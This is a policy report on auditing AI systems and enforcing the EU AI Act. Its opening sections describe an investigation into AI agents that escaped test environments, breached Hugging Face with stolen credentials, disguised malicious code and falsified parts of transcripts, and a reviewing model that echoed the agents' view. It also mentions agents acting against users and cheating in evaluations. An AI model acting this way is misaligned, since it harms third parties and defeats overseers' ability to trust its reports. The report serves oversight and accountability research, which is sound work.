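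OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data, for a total of six days. They interviewed nine researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

The return visits greatly improved the investigation. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From the results, METR estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

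OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they cooperated and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, which it had switched off for the tests, would have stopped the attack. They also did not examine how well the company had investigated itself or what it planned to fix.

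These limits mattered because OpenAI had missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed this on the day the investigators published. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

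OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask who knew about the warnings and why nobody stopped the tests, which are the central questions for holding the company to account. Neither organization saw OpenAI's report before it came out, and neither could confirm its claims. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI had engaged those advisers itself.

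OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but it makes the report more informative than a redacted report without one.

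METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. It also relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stands by its conclusions. A fee from a common fund would not have removed this pressure, but a legal right to investigate the next incident would have.

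The EU's authorities also relied heavily on what OpenAI disclosed. The company had publicly confirmed the breach by 28 July, when Stan reported it, a few days before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the AI Office before it told the public. The documents it later volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. According to The Next Web, the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal prototype that did most of the work. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law did not require a report because it defines reportable incidents narrowly.

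### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because an evaluator who sees only the model that goes on sale will never examine an internal prototype.

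By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to give evaluators access, but on quite different terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own agreed scope.

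| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
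| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | OpenAI can redact non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

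Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat their work as an independent check on OpenAI.

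Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, a non-profit research lab, but provides computing power, devices and office space. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

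The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, and Transluce could not publish its findings if it found a similar danger in another prototype. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending the report only to the researchers whose tests Transluce criticises, but the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is examining.

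Apollo's terms are stronger in one respect. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is more troubling. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but employees will probably be the only source for some important facts.

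Delaying the publication of findings can be reasonable. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, since criminals could otherwise exploit it. OpenAI wanted similar terms for its assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed delay, with an exception for urgent dangers to the public, would allow time for repairs. An open-ended delay would let a company release a model before publishing unfavourable findings about it.

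The new terms are still better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR still reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The evaluation therefore still had value, but readers could not know what an evaluator who didn't need the company's approval would have added.

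Bank examiners work for a public authority, so a bank cannot end an inspection because it dislikes the findings, but under all these arrangements an AI company can decline to renew its agreement. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of auditors who are more independent but have less access. The EU would do best to use both. Embedded evaluators can find problems that nobody outside would think to look for, and auditors who don't depend on an agreement with the company can repeat the tests on released models.

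OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to this before any law required it. Cooperation has also produced information that regulators did not have. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR obtained internal models and non-public records from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR might have learned less if its relationship with the companies had been hostile. This is a good reason to keep voluntary access alongside compulsory powers, but not to rely on it for the cases a company would most like to keep quiet.

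### Grading independence

The three investigators at OpenAI also depended on the company's technology. The transcripts were far too long for them to read in six days, so they analysed most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model whose copies had taken part in the attack.

METR reports that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy may have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it were.

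Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way to describe such an audit more precisely than by calling it "independent". They give it three separate grades from 0 to 3:

- **The auditor.** A company reviewing itself gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access.
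- **The underlying technology.** An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines gets 0. The grade rises as the two have fewer components in common, and a human who personally repeats a check gets 3 for that check.
- **The evidence.** The AI's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that the company controls get 1. Records that reveal any later tampering get 2. Those that the company could not have fabricated in the first place get 3.

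An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. A notified body that a vendor hires would get a 2 as an auditor, but if it relied on the vendor's own logs, the whole audit would get a 1.

The grade for technology matters because auditors built on the same model share its blind spots. If those blind spots hide 10% of faults, at least 10% will escape no matter how many such auditors are added. An auditor built on a different model could catch some of them, though some faults are hard for every auditor to find.

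On this scale, METR and Redwood would probably score 2 as auditors, since OpenAI invited them and they had no enforceable rights. Their evidence would score 1 at most, because it came from OpenAI's records and the agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments. Any finding based only on Sol's analysis would score 0 for technology, and so 0 overall, while findings that the investigators checked by hand would score higher.

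The overall grade is a harsh summary. An excellent audit with one weak point can score the same as a company's praise of itself, so auditors should publish all three grades. The grades measure independence, not accuracy, and a Sol-assisted finding may well be true. They also don't show whether the evidence is complete. The first 285 transcripts could all have been genuine and still have left out most of the agents involved. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state separately which records they used, whether the collection was complete and what they excluded.

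An evaluator could raise its technology grade by using a different developer's model, but OpenAI is unlikely to want its confidential transcripts on a rival's servers. Running a model with downloadable weights on computers at OpenAI's offices would avoid this problem. That model might be less capable than Sol at analyzing the transcripts, so the investigators could use both and read the passages where the results differed themselves.

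## Whether mandatory audits become box-ticking

An auditor can be independent, work from records that nobody could have forged, and still examine the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade for independence yields only "well-attested irrelevance". Critics of mandatory audits think most of them have this problem.

### What the critics claim

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic account of how audits become box-ticking. During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to institutions such as hospitals and universities. The new auditors often could not judge the work itself, such as whether a lecture was any good, so they checked whether the university had a procedure for reviewing lectures and kept minutes of the reviews. Power argues that audits drift in this way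 towards whatever is easy to check, and that organisations learn to supply it. Sometimes a separate office produces the paperwork while the real work carries on as before. In other cases, staff change how they work so that it looks good on paper, which can be worse.

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit-washing", the use of a weak audit to win trust that a product has not earned. On this view, a weak audit can do more harm than no audit because it stops customers and regulators from asking questions they would otherwise have asked.

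People also use "box-ticking" as an insult for any paperwork they dislike, so the term needs a definition. An audit has become box-ticking if a company can get a better result without improving what the audit is meant to protect. A narrow audit can avoid this problem. For example, a brake check doesn't cover a car's steering, but a car with bad brakes can't pass it.

### A model of proxy compliance

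Burnat and Davidson (2026) turned the critique into a mathematical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. An AI vendor chooses how much evidence to provide about its system, such as documents and test results, and how much effort to put into making the system less harmful. A customer buys the system if the evidence reaches a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor's expected fine depends on how likely the system is to cause harm and how likely it is that usable evidence of the harm exists.

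The vendor provides only the minimum evidence required, because providing more would cost money and make fines more likely. Its effort on safety depends on its chance of getting caught. A customer that cannot easily switch vendors gains little from finding problems, so it monitors less, and the vendor then makes less effort. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be worth preventing.

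In their worked example, the system causes harm with probability 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces this to 0.37 when the customer is locked in and to 0.27 when switching is easier. An independent audit adds a risk of exposure that the vendor does not control. The vendor's own documents contribute 0.18 to its exposure, and an audit that adds another 0.42 is enough to eliminate the harm, even with a locked-in customer.

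Documents can still be useful. By the same equations, doubling the evidence requirement reduces the harm for a locked-in customer to about 0.25, slightly lower than with easier switching. But the model assumes that the documents help somebody detect harm. If they did not, the harm would stay at about 0.51 however many the vendor produced.

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers in their model for illustration, and audits are powerful in it because they assume that the audits are independent and that someone enforces the findings. They warn that a third-party audit can itself become proxy compliance when the auditor and the company share an interest in looking rigorous. Three existing audit mandates provide some evidence on whether this happens.

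### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test them every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. As written, the law goes further than the EU AI Act, which leaves providers to assess their own hiring tools.

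The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.75 but not to change the tool.

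The employer also largely decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study uses the term "null compliance" because a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer might have broken it, but it might also not use the kind of tool the law covers, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have put the report where applicants will not find it.

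Employers also have a good reason not to publish unfavourable audits. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 could help start a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Employers are therefore more likely to publish favourable audits, which may be why nearly all the ratios that the students found were above 0.8.

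In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find, 116 in all. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. The results were less favorable than the earlier ones. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, although most of the ratios in those audits could still be above 0.8 because each audit contains many.

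The larger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditors left those applicants out of the calculations. Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women advance, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.75. If the 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 30/150, or 20%, and the true ratio 0.5. If all 50 advanced, the rate would be 80/150, or 53%, and the ratio 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 in the worst case. On the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

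Other audits were only loosely connected to actual hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some audits used artificial test data, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. For tools that score candidates, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. But an employer might interview only the top 5%, where groups can differ greatly even if equal shares of each score above the median.

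Some companies nevertheless advertised the results, which is audit-washing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result in green as "clear".

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same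 material.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Better enforcement would catch employers that publish nothing, but it would not fix the audits themselves, because the law permits most of their weaknesses. Local Law 144 as written fails the test for box-ticking, because an employer can improve its numbers by using pooled data or escape the audit by giving the tool's score a little less weight.

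### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a richer record. Online platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). OpenAI will therefore have to pay for yearly outside audits of ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA. The AI Act does not require such yearly audits.

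Auditors under the DSA have found fault with most platforms, which refutes the charge of box-ticking only if box-ticking means passing everybody. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that of the 19 audits in the first round, published in 2024, all but Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative opinion overall. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that the duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in that round. KPMG is itself one of the main auditors.

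But these totals cover every duty in the law. The central duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require a platform to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read the first 19 reports and found that auditors had mostly passed their clients on these articles. The auditors checked that a risk assessment existed, that it linked each risk to some countermeasure, and that the policies met the law's formal requirements.

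One example fits Power's description almost exactly. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search could have asked whether any recent feature needed this assessment, but instead they recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one.

The law does not say what an adequate risk assessment looks like, which gave auditors an excuse. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some of the compliance benchmarks came from the platforms. Checking could be poor even where the duties were more definite. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined how the auditors of 19 services verified the platforms' transparency data and found significant problems that recurred across platforms.

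In the first round, auditors also declined to give an opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating them. An association of large audit firms had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Firms that could be sued have reason to be cautious, but their refusal removes a second opinion where it would be most useful. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

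X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the association's advice and gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and moderation affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it. The company refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the association's guidance and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

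The law allows platforms to change auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But X switched just after rejecting a critical report, and of the 19 platforms that had completed two rounds of audits, only AliExpress also switched. An auditor who saw this could reasonably conclude that harsh reports lose clients.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the latest round on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete. FTI, an independent auditor, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users. The company argued that doing so would push people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy, an argument FTI rejected.

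*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) recounts how the Commission and national authorities searched the first set of reports for the most prominent and recurrent risks. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes the result as an almost exhaustive map of the platforms' failings, in which the regulators nevertheless judged the platforms' countermeasures generally effective. That conclusion is generous, given that nearly every audit in that round had found at least one breach. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it bases its enforcement decisions on its own investigations, and audits can add to the factual background.

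### The PIP breast implants

New York's employers and the platforms could operate without first satisfying an auditor. A notified body, by contrast, can withhold the approval a manufacturer needs to sell its product. The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved file. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

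PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. From 1997 it assessed PIP's quality management system and the design of the implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always by appointment. The EU's Court of Justice records that in those years TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder told the police that staff hid the traces of the unapproved gel before each visit. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptured implants.

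TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's file, which described a good product, and its management system, which would have produced one if PIP had followed it. Elisabeth Schmitt, who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, argued that PIP's invoices would have exposed the fraud by showing that the company was not using the approved silicone.

Her case reached the Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court accepted that the system exists to protect patients, but held that national law governs when a negligent body must compensate them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

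A French commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, the women who won had waited more than a decade since the implants came off the market.

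Under the European ruling, a notified body must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, which gives it an incentive to look at less so that it has to investigate less often. National liability law can correct this by holding the body to what a careful examiner would have found, but the French cases show that companies cannot easily predict how courts will apply that standard. The EU dealt with the gap more directly in its 2017 medical-device regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

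The AI Act does not include this rule. A vendor of face-recognition software could therefore have one version certified and install a cheaper one at the stadium. This fraud would be easier to catch than PIP's, because an examiner can compare digital fingerprints of the certified and installed versions, but someone would still have to go to the stadium to check what is installed.

### The case for the paperwork

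Defenders of mandatory audits can concede much of this and still think the mandates worthwhile. Documentation requirements force companies to run tests they would otherwise skip. Somebody has to calculate an impact ratio before a New York employer can publish it, and attempts to do so revealed that many employers did not know the race or sex of the people they were screening. FTI's request for X's missing assessment exposed a gap that X might otherwise never have had to admit.

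Documents also help later reviewers who have more time or better motives. The Comptroller's staff used audits that employers had published to find 17 potential problems, and Gerchick and colleagues used such audits to reconstruct the effect of the missing data. If Local Law 144 had not required publication, the city's own count of one problem in 32 reviews might have stood. Records can still go unused, as when the examiner did not open PIP's invoices.

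The best argument for documentation duties is that a record can be useful even if the first person to check it does a poor job. But the record has to contain something the company could not easily invent, such as raw test results, dated logs or the identity of the version tested. A statement that the company takes bias seriously would not help a later reviewer.

There is weaker evidence for another of the defenders' expectations, that audits will improve with repetition as companies learn what auditors want and auditors get better at finding what companies hide. Liberties, a network of civil-liberties groups, compared the first two sets of risk assessments under the DSA and found no meaningful change in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. In New York, the law requires an audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the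 25 audit reports from 2023. Nearly all of the follow-ups had the same auditor and the same type of data as the 2023 reports.

Child protection is the encouraging exception. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most companies compared their practices with them in the 2026 round. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s gaining access and of criminals recruiting children. The clearer standard seems to have changed what companies wrote within about a year. Guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because Pornhub had the same guidelines, and the Commission had issued guidelines on elections in 2024 without the same effect. A change in what companies write also may not reflect a change in what they do.

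### Audits that measurably changed conduct

A few studies measured whether conduct itself changed. Of these, the Gujarat experiment comes closest to testing third-party audits. In it, factories polluted less once their auditors no longer depended on them for work.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's regulator had picked at random for safety inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012) compares 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The study shows that mandatory checks need not be box-ticking, but it does not show that private auditors would have the same effect, because the inspectors were public officials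 who could impose fines.

The best example from AI is an audit that no law required. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

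The comparison suggests that naming the companies made a difference, though they were not a random sample. They could also have tuned their software to the type of photograph in the test. Even so, a company could not improve its score by writing a better policy, because the test measured how its software performed.

What the auditor examined is probably the most important difference between the audits that worked and those that did not. In Gujarat, an examiner measured smoke, and in the face-analysis study, researchers measured errors in software that was on sale. TÜV Rheinland examined a description of the implants, and DSA auditors mostly examined descriptions of how platforms manage risk. New York's auditors calculated an outcome, but often from data that had little to do with the employer's own hiring.

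The successful cases depended on more than measurement. The companies could not choose a more lenient examiner, and a bad result led to a fine or public embarrassment. By contrast, X could replace its auditor, and Pornhub could accept a negative rating because verifying every user's age might have cost it more. Employers in New York risked little by publishing nothing, so mainly those that complied risked embarrassment.

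Surprise inspections probably matter most where a company can make its product look better than it is for the examiner, as PIP did. They matter less for an honest company with a poor test method, which needs an examiner who understands the method and has time to explain what is wrong with it.

By these criteria, the AI Act's assessments will vary widely. A notified body that tests the stadium's face recognition on its own set of faces will measure the product, even though the vendor chose the body and pays it. A hiring-tool provider that checks its own documentation under internal control is much closer to what Power described. Examiners with limited time will tend to focus on the vendor's quality management system, the only half of their job that has a cited standard so far. When authorities designate and monitor notified bodies, they could counter this by asking how often each body ran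 its own tests and how often those tests contradicted the vendor's.

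## What happens after an audit finds a fault

Suppose a notified body retests the stadium's face recognition two years after certifying it. The vendor's file lists one false alarm per 10,000 innocent visitors, but the body measures ten, so guards are stopping about 40 innocent people at a full match instead of four. If the body concludes that the software no longer meets the AI Act's requirements, Article 44 requires it to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the vendor fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The measure must be proportionate, and the vendor can appeal.

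Under Article 45, the notified body reports its decision to the authority that designated it and to the other notified bodies. The article doesn't require it to tell the market surveillance authority, the regulator that can order a product off the market. That regulator may have to rely on the designating authority to pass on the decision, or on the vendor, which must report a system it knows to be dangerous. A notified body can be fined for breaking the rules on independence and competence, but the Act's list of finable duties doesn't include Article 45.

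### From a finding to a recall

Without a certificate, the vendor should stop selling the software, but the copy at the stadium keeps running. If the vendor does nothing about it, a market surveillance authority can step in under Article 79:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it against all the Act's requirements. It can demand the documentation and the training data, and the source code as a last resort.
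2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the vendor does not comply, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The others have three months to object. If nobody does, authorities across the EU must restrict the system too. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

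A vendor banned in Austria could therefore keep selling in Spain for up to six months while the Commission decides. For AI in products such as medical devices, authorities follow the recall procedure in the law covering that product, if it gives equivalent protection.

Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. For instance, alarms at the turnstiles might cause a crush even though the software's error rate matches the one stated in its certificate. The authority can then order the vendor to remove the danger everywhere in the EU. The vendor must comply even if the system is certified, but it has broken no rule and so cannot be fined for the original danger. This power is a useful safeguard while the standards are incomplete, because an examiner who followed a poor standard may have approved a poor product.

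### What a company can be fined

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned use of AI;
- €15 million or 3% for breaking the duties of a provider;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving a notified body or authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000 for selling non-compliant software and up to €200,000 for misleading its auditor. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines for the same offences would be €300 million and €100 million.

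The maximum fine for deceiving an auditor is well below the maximum for the fault itself, but it should be higher if the aim is to make audits reliable. Authorities can partly offset this when they set the fine, since they must consider whether the company reported the breach and how far it cooperated. A company that reports its own breach should therefore pay less than one that waits for someone else to find it.

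### Faults in a general-purpose model

Only the Commission can act against the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 93 lets it request that the provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (which cover matters such as documentation and copyright), take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any safety commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

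The Commission can demand safety measures only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. An alarming report by an evaluator the company hired does not meet this condition, though it can prompt the Commission to start its own evaluation. The experts the Commission appoints must be independent of every AI provider, which may rule out the evaluators who found the problem.

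Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market without first evaluating it, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a milder fix. The Commission would be unwise to rely on this reading, because a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harsher measure anyway.

Withdrawal also works only for some models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If it did switch a model off, every product built on that model would stop working or need a replacement model.

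Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if a provider breaks its duties intentionally or negligently. Stan notes that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine, so a company can be fined even if its model is safe. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

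### Who gets to read the findings

| Record | Who receives it | Whether the Act makes it public |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and declaration of conformity | Provider and authorities | Yes, for most Annex III systems |
| Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of a certificate | Provider, designating authority, other notified bodies | No |
| Report of a notified body's periodic audit | Provider; the designating authority can ask about the work | No |
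| Report of a serious incident with a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority, which informs the Commission | No |
| The AI Office's decision that an AI system breaks the rules | The company | Yes, with the company's name and any penalty |

The public database lists a system's status, which can be "recalled", but the entry need not explain why. The database has no field for a suspended certificate or a refused application. A stadium operator looking up the software might find a certificate number and an expiry date without learning that an examiner had doubts. Medical scanners and other regulated products do not appear unless they also fall under Annex III.

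Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, source code and the purpose of inspections and audits. Some of this confidentiality is necessary, since a criminal could use a full report to learn how to fool the system. But an error rate for each group of people is seldom a trade secret. Notified bodies could publish a page listing the version tested, the tests they ran themselves and the results. Outsiders found the gaps in New York's hiring audits only because the law required employers to publish some information.

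Equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights can see more than the public. Article 77 lets them obtain a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for tests. Since the Omnibus, they have to get the documents through the market surveillance authority, so a slow authority now delays them as well.

### Complaints and explanations

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints an "essential contribution" to enforcement. The authority must take them into account, but the Act itself does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under EU data-protection law, by contrast, people can go to court if the regulator ignores their complaint.

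*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the AI Office's own complaints tool for the public, a separate route for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The public tool covers matters that only the AI Office may supervise.

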